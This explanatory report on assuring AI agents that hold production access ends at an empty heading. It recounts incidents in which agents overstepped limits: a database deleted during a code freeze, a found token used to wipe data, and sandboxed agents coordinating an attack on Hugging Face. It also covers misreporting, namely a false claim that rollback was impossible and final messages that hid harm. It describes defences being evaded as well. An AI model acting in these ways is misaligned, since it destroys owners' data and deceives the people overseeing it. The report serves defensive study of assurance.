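# Assurance for AI agents with access to production systems

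## What production access is and what assurance means

Organisations have begun to let AI agents work on the live computer systems that run their business. These agents restart services, change settings and run commands against databases, with or without a person approving each step. In engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence that others can check. For an agent with this kind of access, the property people care about most is usually that it will not delete, expose or break something the business cannot do without.

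### Agents, tools and credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a task, runs any tool call in its output and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without such a loop as an agent. A run's trace is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results.

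A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model calls it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly released tools and estimated their use from download counts. By that measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Because downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool, these figures show what people equip their agents to do, which may exceed what the agents actually do.

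Tools matter because they determine which actions an agent can take. If a model prone to some error has only reasoning tools, it can only write the error down, but with a tool that modifies databases, the same error can destroy data. Agents have deleted live databases, as Stein notes in passing, and the best-known case is the Replit deletion of 2025.

A system acts on a tool call only if it accepts the credential sent with the call, which is a password, key or token that carries certain permissions. These permissions limit an agent more firmly than instructions do. A model may ignore an instruction to leave the payments table alone, but if its credential has no write permission on that table, the write fails whatever the model outputs. Security engineers call giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs "least privilege".

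The distinction matters more for agents because of prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance issued jointly with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of phishing emails that induce an email-monitoring agent to download malware. System logs are exposed in much the same way because they often contain names, addresses and search terms that strangers typed.

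### Degrees of access

A production system is a live system that users or the business depend on. Engineers normally try a change first on a staging copy, which resembles the live system but has no customers on it, so a mistake there wastes some time but does little other harm. Production access means credentials and tools that let an agent read or change the live system. The term covers very different kinds of access.

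An imaginary online shop has an order system that accepts payments, records orders and passes them to the warehouse. An agent handles the system's incidents. When checkouts start timing out at three in the morning, the agent reads the logs, looks for a cause and acts on what it finds. It can restart services, change configuration and run database statements. Its goal is similar to an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, "minimise downtime for this server". The agent takes 200 actions a day, or 73,000 a year.

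At the lowest level of access, the agent can only read logs. It can't break anything directly, but it could still leak customer data if it had any channel to the outside. At the next level, the agent proposes a change, such as a database statement, and an engineer decides whether to run it. This safeguard depends on how carefully the engineer reviews the change, and attention may lapse at three in the morning. At the third level, the agent makes reversible changes itself, such as restarting a service or raising a connection limit that someone can lower again. However, restoring the old setting doesn't recover any orders the shop lost while the new one was in force. At the highest level, the agent can make changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting rows that have no backup or emailing every customer.

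A single tool can allow anything from reading data to deleting it. For example, a tool that runs arbitrary database statements can count last night's orders or drop the orders table. A list of an agent's tools is therefore of little use for judging its access unless the list also includes permissions.

The amount of evidence an owner should want rises along the same scale, even when the agent's output stays the same. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main concerns are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, nobody may notice a subtle error until it causes a failure in production, and the agent will make the next such decision unsupervised. The main concerns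 then become how severe a failure would be and how consistently the agent behaves from one run to the next.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the largest dataset on how far organisations have gone. It analyses 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' use of the company's Claude models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. One group of calls consisted of deploying fixes to production web applications. These figures are rough because a Claude model did the classifying, and the company could not always tell a real action from a simulated one or see what review happened afterwards. At the 0.8% rate, the shop agent would still take 584 irreversible actions a year, between one and two a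 day.

*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries, conducted for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body. None of the organisations had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents where they could validate outcomes and where errors were limited or reversible, and many made agents stop at a checkpoint until a person approved the next step. A sample of 25 organisations is only illustrative, but both sources suggest that access to live systems is already common, while unsupervised access that allows irreversible actions is not.

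### Assurance, trust, capability and controls

NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition of assurance from an international standard: "Grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved." Under this definition, assurance applies to specific claims about an agent, not to the agent as a whole.

Trust, unlike assurance, is a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) distinguishes it from trustworthiness, the properties of the system that would justify that reliance. Trust can grow without producing anything that someone else could examine. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, a coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had presumably learned something real about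 the agent, but that knowledge stayed in their heads, where a colleague, an auditor or an insurer could not use it.

Trust also differs from person to person in ways that the task does not explain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, asked them to rate the autonomy they granted across 11 activities. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities, which suggests that access decisions may not already follow the risk of the work. However, 70.3% of the variation was explained by neither the activity nor the developer's general attitude.

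Most benchmarks measure capability, the ability to do the task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that average benchmark accuracy does not settle whether a system is reliable. A claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, supporting evidence and an operational envelope, meaning the tasks, systems, permissions and conditions that the claim covers. Suppose the shop agent chooses the right action 99.9% of the time. That is an excellent score, but it still means 73 wrong actions a year. The shop may not care if all 73 are needless restarts, but it will care very much if one of them deletes a month of orders, and the average is the same in both cases. A score based on outcomes also misses an agent that clears every incident by switching off the fraud check, which is why Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to include unacceptable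 processes as well as wrong results.

Security controls are measures that prevent or limit harm. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended several for agents, including minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring and thorough logging. Assurance concerns whether such controls work, and Reid and colleagues reserve the term "assurance activities" for checks on them. The shop puts a control in place when it gives its agent a credential that cannot delete orders. It gets some evidence that the control works when an engineer tries to delete an order with that credential, fails, and records the date and configuration. An administrator might later widen the credential's permissions to fix something urgent and forget to narrow them again. Only a fresh check would then reveal that the control was gone, because the written policy would still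 describe it.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to the doubts that remain. For example, the shop might claim that its agent will not delete a customer's order while handling an incident. As evidence, it might cite 500 simulated incidents on the staging copy, in which the agent deleted no orders. The shop would then have to argue that this result should hold in production because the model, the harness and the permissions are the same, and the simulated incidents resemble the real ones.

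A critic should focus on the argument, because evidence can be genuine and still not support the claim. If the staging credential was read-only, the 500 clean runs establish that the credential blocked deletions, but not what the agent would do if it could delete. If the staging database is tiny, a statement that finishes at once there might time out on the live system and lead the agent to look for a workaround that no test had provoked.

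Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, regard this as the main weakness in assurance for agents. They write that claims without evidence create baseless confidence, and that collecting evidence without claims makes testing unfocused. Having both without a sound argument connecting them is worse in one respect, because it looks like assurance. They also distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. Both are separate from the decision to put the system into service, which also depends on need, cost and schedule. Their subject is military, but the same reasoning and distinctions apply to a shop.

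Companies give new engineers production access after some interviews and a few weeks of supervision, without inspecting their brains, so a sceptic might ask why agents need more assurance than that. Dykstra (2026) answers in *Accountable partial understanding* that delegation to people works because many accountability mechanisms already surround it. A colleague who signs off on a change can face questions and sanctions, whereas nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. Review meetings and audits evolved to match the pace of human work. Outsiders can steer an agent through anything it reads, which is easier than deceiving an employee. People also say when a task is beyond them, while language models produce equally fluent text whether or not they have a sound basis for it.

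The last contrast is probably too sharp. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent is somewhat sensitive to its own uncertainty, though Anthropic adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The other differences seem harder to dismiss, and the difference in responsibility would remain even if the models became much better.

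### When evidence arrives and who has to accept it

Kinds of assurance differ in whether they provide evidence about an agent before it gets access, while it operates, or after it has acted.

| Time | Kinds of assurance | What the shop could show |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Testing; checks on restricted permissions; shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live inputs while the shop records its proposed actions without carrying them out; certification | Results of simulated incidents; failed attempts to delete an order with the agent's credential |
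| During operation | Runtime verification, which checks the trace against a formally stated rule; runtime enforcement, which blocks or holds an action that would break a rule; staged authority, which widens access step by step | This week's rule violations and blocked actions; the agent's record at its present level of access |
| After the fact | Audit trails, which let others establish who did what, on whose authority and with what result; remote attestation, which gives hardware-backed evidence of which software ran; incident analysis | A reconstruction of the night the checkout failed |

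Only evidence gathered before an agent has access can help prevent the first accident, but that evidence can go out of date. Pan and colleagues treat it as valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same, so a new model version or a rewritten prompt can invalidate months of testing. Richard and colleagues add that some evidence can only come from a system in use, so deciding whether to deploy it is a continuing process. An organization must therefore grant some access to learn whether access was justified, and organizations usually start by granting limited access.

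The people who must accept the evidence want different things from it. The owner of the order system, who is accountable when it fails, wants shorter outages and no lost orders. Security staff want to know what an attacker could achieve by planting text in a log. Customers can't see the shop's internal records, so they have to rely on a contract or an outside certificate. An insurer needs some idea of how often losses will occur and how large they will be.

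Regulators want to know whether a firm understands what it has deployed. APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry in April 2026. It found that assurance practices were not keeping pace with AI, that systems for managing identity and access had not yet adjusted to agents, and that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents. APRA now expects those teams to be able to assess agents independently, which for many will mean hiring or training people before they can judge any evidence.

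## How agents have damaged production systems

In four well-documented cases, an agent damaged a live system while doing ordinary work, with nobody attacking it. Each time, the agent had more access than the work required.

### Three deleted databases

Replit runs a platform where an agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted its live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and according to SaaStr he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

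The agent could reach the live database because Replit apps then used one database for both development and live customers, which Lemkin had not realised. Afterwards the agent falsely told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began giving each app separate development and production databases.

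Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, lost the platform's database on 26 February 2026 while using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it controls. The agent advised him to keep the other site's setup separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

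The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over his old files, and he didn't notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform to destroy everything Terraform had created, because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, who let it run. The command deleted the database, the network and the automated backups, along with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

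An AI agent took nine seconds to delete the production data of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment on 24 April 2026. It was running in the coding tool Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, under written rules against destructive commands. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the company's whole account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the production data.

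Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered all the data. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. He also acknowledged that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the dashboard but could not undo one made through the programming interface, which the agent had used. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both.

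*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) observes that in all three cases the agent's instructions did not stop it, and a layer it could not reach saved the data. Two of the owners, Grigorev and Crane, had that layer by luck. Neither knew that his provider held another copy, so neither could have cited it beforehand as evidence that the business would survive a deletion.

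### The AWS outage and Amazon's reply

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let an agentic coding tool called Kiro change a live system. According to a February 2026 Financial Times report, as summarised by The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times's unnamed sources also attributed a second outage to AI tools. Gizmodo, citing the same report, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer in this case had broader permissions.

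Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, mentioned no customer inquiries, and called the claim of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". Neither side mentioned any lost data.

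The accounts differ more on how serious the outage was, and whether there was another, than on how it happened. Amazon does not deny that engineers were using an AI tool. It called this a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If the Financial Times is right about what Kiro did, the agent chose a destructive step and a permission wrongly allowed it, so both explanations can be true. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, which raises the question of whether agents need new kinds of assurance. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access.

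### Models that left their test environments

Models have also broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026. Testers had told Claude models that they were attacking a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment. As with Lemkin's database, people had wrongly relied on test and live systems being separate.

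*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger escape. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, test environments meant to be sealed off from everything else. Some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and found agents in other sandboxes. One of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attackers reached internal datasets and credentials.

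Wang and colleagues recreated the first step, in which agents begin to coordinate. They gave 70 agents separate workspaces but gave only half of them a key that their task required. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only copy of the board instead, none of 70 agents posted. Even when the prompt prohibited messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted.

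### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Incident reports usually describe the outcome and name a cause that nobody has tested. Wang and colleagues used AI agents, in a system called ROGUE-AI, to collect 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, check them against the most detailed sources available, and rebuild 96 of them offline with invented data. The message board was one of the study's 108 replications.

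Nearly every replication has a matched control that lacks only the hazard blamed in the incident report. In the Replit replication, for example, the agent has to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's automated tests wipe and recreate a table, which is in the production database in the incident version and in a temporary database in the control. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore destroys live data only in the incident version. Ordinary code checks the final state of the files and databases for harm, so the result does not depend on what the agent reports.

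The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

For GPT-5.6-luna, one of two OpenAI models in the study, 64 of 357 incident sessions ended in harm, compared with 1 of 549 control sessions, a difference (τ) of about 18 percentage points. Across the five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm, because the tasks alone almost never led to it.

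The study's headline figure is that it reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but the five models caused harm at least once in only 57 of them. Another 39 reproduced the harm only in follow-up runs, 23 with older or weaker models and 16 after changes such as allowing more turns or restoring a missing product detail. The 89% therefore mostly supports the claim that the reported incidents could have happened as described. The 18% to 33% range is a better guide to how often the five models repeat them, though it may date quickly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on a subset of 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

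Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. An owner can therefore judge the risk of harm better from the hazards in the system than from the choice of model. Results in the Replit case still varied by model. Overall, the five models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 repeated runs. Two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, stopped to ask for permission.

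The exact rates are open to doubt, partly because the replications are simulations built by AI agents. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications, only 6 of its versions matched the originals on whether the harm recurred. In 7 of the reproduced replications, the hazard was not the only difference between the control and the incident version, which may inflate the hazard's apparent effect.

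### Root causes

Of the 253 incidents, 199 were verified, involved harm caused by an action an agent chose, and could in principle be reconstructed with the method. Wang and colleagues assigned each of these a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. Only 72 of the 199 caused harm outside research and testing, and their root causes look very different from those of all 199.

| Root cause | Meaning | All 199 incidents | 72 with harm in the wild |
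|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent acted on a prompt injection, for example in a web page or email | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | The agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed or limited | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | The agent left the scope of its task to reach its goal | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
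| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 8 | 7 |

The other 30 incidents involved malicious or altered components (21), false statements that someone relied on (6), recovery attempts that made an error worse (2) and persuasion in conversation (1).

Prompt injection dominates the full list because researchers demonstrate it so often. It accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks they showed to work on shipped products. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker. Incidents without an attacker also account for most of the list's recent growth. They rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

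To find out why agents took harmful steps, Wang and colleagues had the same model choose the step again in 208 harmful sessions, changing one thing each time. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed the harm. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53 sessions); some sessions had both causes. But in 22 of 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent had seen the hazard and still took the step.

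### Warnings and defences

On the replications where the models failed most, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Wang and colleagues then added to every tool output a warning that named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database. Harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. When the note named the hazard but not the consequence, harm occurred in 58% to 82% of sessions, compared with 83% to 98% for a neutral note of the same length. Repeating the user's rule did little better, with harm in 67% to 80% of sessions.

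Warnings of this kind can cover only hazards that somebody already knows about. Lemkin could not have warned his agent that the database was shared, because he believed there were two.

The study also tested defences taken from the incident reports and from vendors' fixes. For some defences, it added versions of the incident designed to get past the defence and do the same harm. The table combines the sessions of all five models.

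| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in adapted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels addressed to the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists, spending caps and narrower credentials | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

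Checks on tool calls worked well until the harmful action took a different form. One check blocked a list of forbidden paths, but GPT-5.6-luna fetched the same data from a path not on the list. More exact checks worked better. An outside tool that had changed after an agent approved it caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when approval depended on a cryptographic fingerprint of the tool's description.

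Confirmation has a perfect score partly because the simulated user approved only actions the task called for. Real approvers are less reliable. Grigorev saw that his agent was about to destroy infrastructure and let it proceed, because its reasoning looked sound and he did not know the state file had changed. Confirmation can also leave work unfinished. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it.

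### Demonstrated exploits and real losses

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records from 2022 to 2026 and focuses mainly on the gap between what researchers demonstrate and what happens in practice. It counts a record as realised harm only if a real party suffered a consequence. The Replit deletion meets this criterion, but EchoLeak, a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, does not, because nobody documented a customer who lost anything.

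In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those involved realised harm. Nearly all of the 81 were either attacks observed in the wild (44) or failures with no adversary (34). Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations accounted for 242 of the 336 records but only 3 cases of realised harm. The share of records with realised harm, 24%, is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. It also depends on who publishes, and rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

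Attackers are much more prominent in this registry than in the ROGUE-AI study, where only 10 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm involved an attacker. Differences in scope probably explain much of this. The ROGUE-AI study puts attack campaigns known from threat reports in a separate group and excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, while the registry includes misuse. The narrower selection is more relevant to a company worried about its own agent, but the registry is a reason not to dismiss attackers.

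Both studies find the same gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test includes an attacker's instruction, so even a perfect score would provide no evidence about a deletion like Grigorev's. They disclose a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that sells security products for agents, but this finding points to a weakness in the usual focus on attacks.

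### What public reports leave out

This evidence comes from public reports, which often get details wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name, and found 2 whose own sources contradicted them. In one of these, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

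Short accounts also leave out causes. Fortune (2026) traced the DataTalks.Club deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's longer account adds the decision to combine two projects, the replaced state file, and his own choice to let the command run. An owner might want to guard against any of these.

Incident reports tend to omit the details that matter most for assurance. Kumar and colleagues could not determine the agent's level of tool access in any of their 487 records, and in 390 the sources did not show how existing safeguards had performed. Companies also rarely publicise when a safeguard worked. An owner can therefore learn from incident reports which failures are possible, but not how likely they are or how often a given control prevents them.

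### Causes that assurance has to address

The shop agent could fail in most of these ways, and several of the causes of these failures have little to do with its language model. Its owner would need evidence of what each credential, configuration file and test script connects to, since Lemkin, Grigorev and the PocketOS agent were all mistaken about this. The agent can also use any token it finds, so a list of the permissions its owner meant to grant may be incomplete. At PocketOS, such a list would have missed the permission the agent used to delete the company's data.

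Written rules alone are weak protection. Agents broke a code freeze, a ban on destructive commands and, in the replication, a ban on messaging. Human approval is stronger, but only if the approver can see what the action will affect. Hostile text has caused few of the documented losses, but it remains a concern for an agent that reads customers' input in logs.

Operators need separate evidence that they can recover a system. Grigorev had daily backups, but the command that deleted his database deleted them too. He now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage, and every night an automated job restores one and runs a query on it.

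Finally, the shop could not rely on the agent to report the damage. If the agent deleted a customer's order, its incident summary might well describe a successful repair. In the ROGUE-AI replications, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

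## Where existing software assurance falls short for agents

Many of the controls missing in these incidents, such as separate test databases, narrow credentials and independent backups, are decades old. Software engineers also have established ways to check that a change is safe before it reaches a live system. These practices depend on assumptions about how programs and people behave, many of which do not hold for agents.

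### Regression tests

A regression test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with a known correct answer. Engineers rerun these tests after every change to check that they haven't broken anything that used to work. One run per test is usually enough because a conventional program gives the same output for the same input.

An agent may act differently each time it is given the same input. A language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely ones, so the shop agent could read the same log on two runs, restart the payment service on the first, and edit its configuration on the second. Each tool result also becomes part of the model's next input, so a small early difference can lead to very different actions later in the run. If a simulated incident leads the agent to delete orders in 1 run out of 100, a test suite that runs the simulation once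 will miss the problem 99% of the time.

Regression tests still work on the harness and the tools, which are conventional code. For example, a test can check that the restart tool restarts only the service named in the call. To test the agent's choices, engineers have to run each case many times and report a failure rate. They also need to check the final state of the database rather than the agent's exact steps, since there may be several acceptable ways to reach that state.

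### Requirements tracing and structural coverage

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Developers who follow it trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches might do something no requirement calls for, so the developers must add the missing test or requirement, remove the code, or justify keeping it.

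A shop's refund tool might contain these three lines:

```
if amount > 100:
    ask_manager()
pay_refund(amount)
```

A test with a refund of 150 runs all three lines, which counts as full statement coverage, but it doesn't cover a refund small enough to skip the manager. Decision coverage is stricter because it requires one test where the condition is true and one where it is false. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Coverage alone wouldn't reveal that the limit should have been 50. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the code with the requirement.

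All of this works only if the program's behaviour lies in code that people can read. The core of the shop agent could look like this:

```
log = read_log()
action = model(log)
run(action)
```

A single test runs every line, and there are no branches, so coverage is complete by any of these measures. Yet the model's billions of numerical weights determine the action, and no engineer can identify which ones implement "do not delete orders". Researchers have tried measuring how much of a neural network their tests activate, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such coverage is limited evidence of a whole system's safety.

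Zheng and colleagues write about vehicles and robots, but their approach also suits the shop. They recommend drawing explicit boundaries around the model and verifying the parts for which engineers can specify correct behavior. The shop could trace the requirement "do not delete orders" to a credential without delete permission, and then to a test that tries to delete an order with it. It could also measure test coverage of the code that checks the agent's tool calls.

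### Code review and change control

Under change control, engineers alter a live system only after a colleague has read the change, automated tests have run, and someone has approved it. Auditors look for such a process when they report on a company's controls under schemes such as SOC 2. The process works because the change exists in readable form before it takes effect.

An agent can write a change and run it within seconds. When the shop agent writes a database statement, that statement is new code, and it may run for the first time in production. The shop's engineers may have carefully reviewed the tool that runs database statements, but they could not have reviewed statements the agent had not yet written.

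The agent can submit a patch through the normal process when a change can wait. For urgent work, engineers can write and review a small set of scripts in advance, such as one that raises the connection limit to no more than 500. No one would review the agent's choice of script, and it might choose badly, but the engineers would know every change it could make.

### Separation of duties and access control

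Separation of duties means that the person who requests a risky change can't also approve it, so a bad change gets through only if two people make a mistake or collude. This protection fails if an agent can act for both of them. At PocketOS, the agent searched for another credential when its own did not work. An agent that found an approver's token this way could approve its own change. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving the agent its own identity, with no approval rights, and keeping approvers' credentials where the agent can't reach them.

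Access control relies on permission holders behaving predictably. When administrators give an employee permission to delete orders, they expect the employee's intentions to stay much the same from day to day. A script's code determines how it will use the permission. Unneeded permissions can therefore sit unused for years. An agent takes its immediate goals from text, so it may use a permission for any purpose suggested by its task, a log entry or a prompt injection.

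The access check still works, but administrators should judge a grant of access by the worst thing the agent could do with it rather than by its intended purpose. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account (an account a program uses to log in). They add that the organisation must turn the agent's written procedures into permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

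### Release control

Engineers record which version of a program they tested and make sure they deploy the same one. If a conventional program worked on Monday and malfunctions on Thursday, they can look up what they changed in between. Both practices depend on the version changing only when the operator changes it.

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompts, memory and tools, and other people control some of these. A vendor might update a hosted model or retire the version the shop tested. The owner of an outside tool might change what the tool does. The agent can also change its own behaviour by saving a note that "the fraud service causes most timeouts" and reading it during the next incident. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers plant false memories using only ordinary queries. The shop's release log would record none of these changes.

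The shop can still pin a dated model version if the vendor offers one, and it can fingerprint its prompts and tool descriptions to detect changes. Memory is harder to handle. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version that needs requalification. An agent that saves a note after every incident would then need retesting after every incident, so the shop might do better to clear the agent's memory each time, though this would erase whatever it had learned.

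### Redundancy and common failures

Engineers also build reliable systems by duplicating components, so that if one fails, the others can catch the failure or outvote it. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million.

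Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99% of the inputs.

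With independent failures, the probability of two or more versions failing on the same input would be:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the probability that no version fails, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. The versions' individual failure rates imply about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The experiment produced 1,255, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

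The students had made the same mistakes without talking to one another. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may give less reliability than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless, and they had tested just one small program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

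*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain probably came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because many of the programs made the same error when finding the smallest circle around three points.

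*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 224 programming problems, voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently. This share fell below 30% when the same model had written all the programs.

### One model checking another

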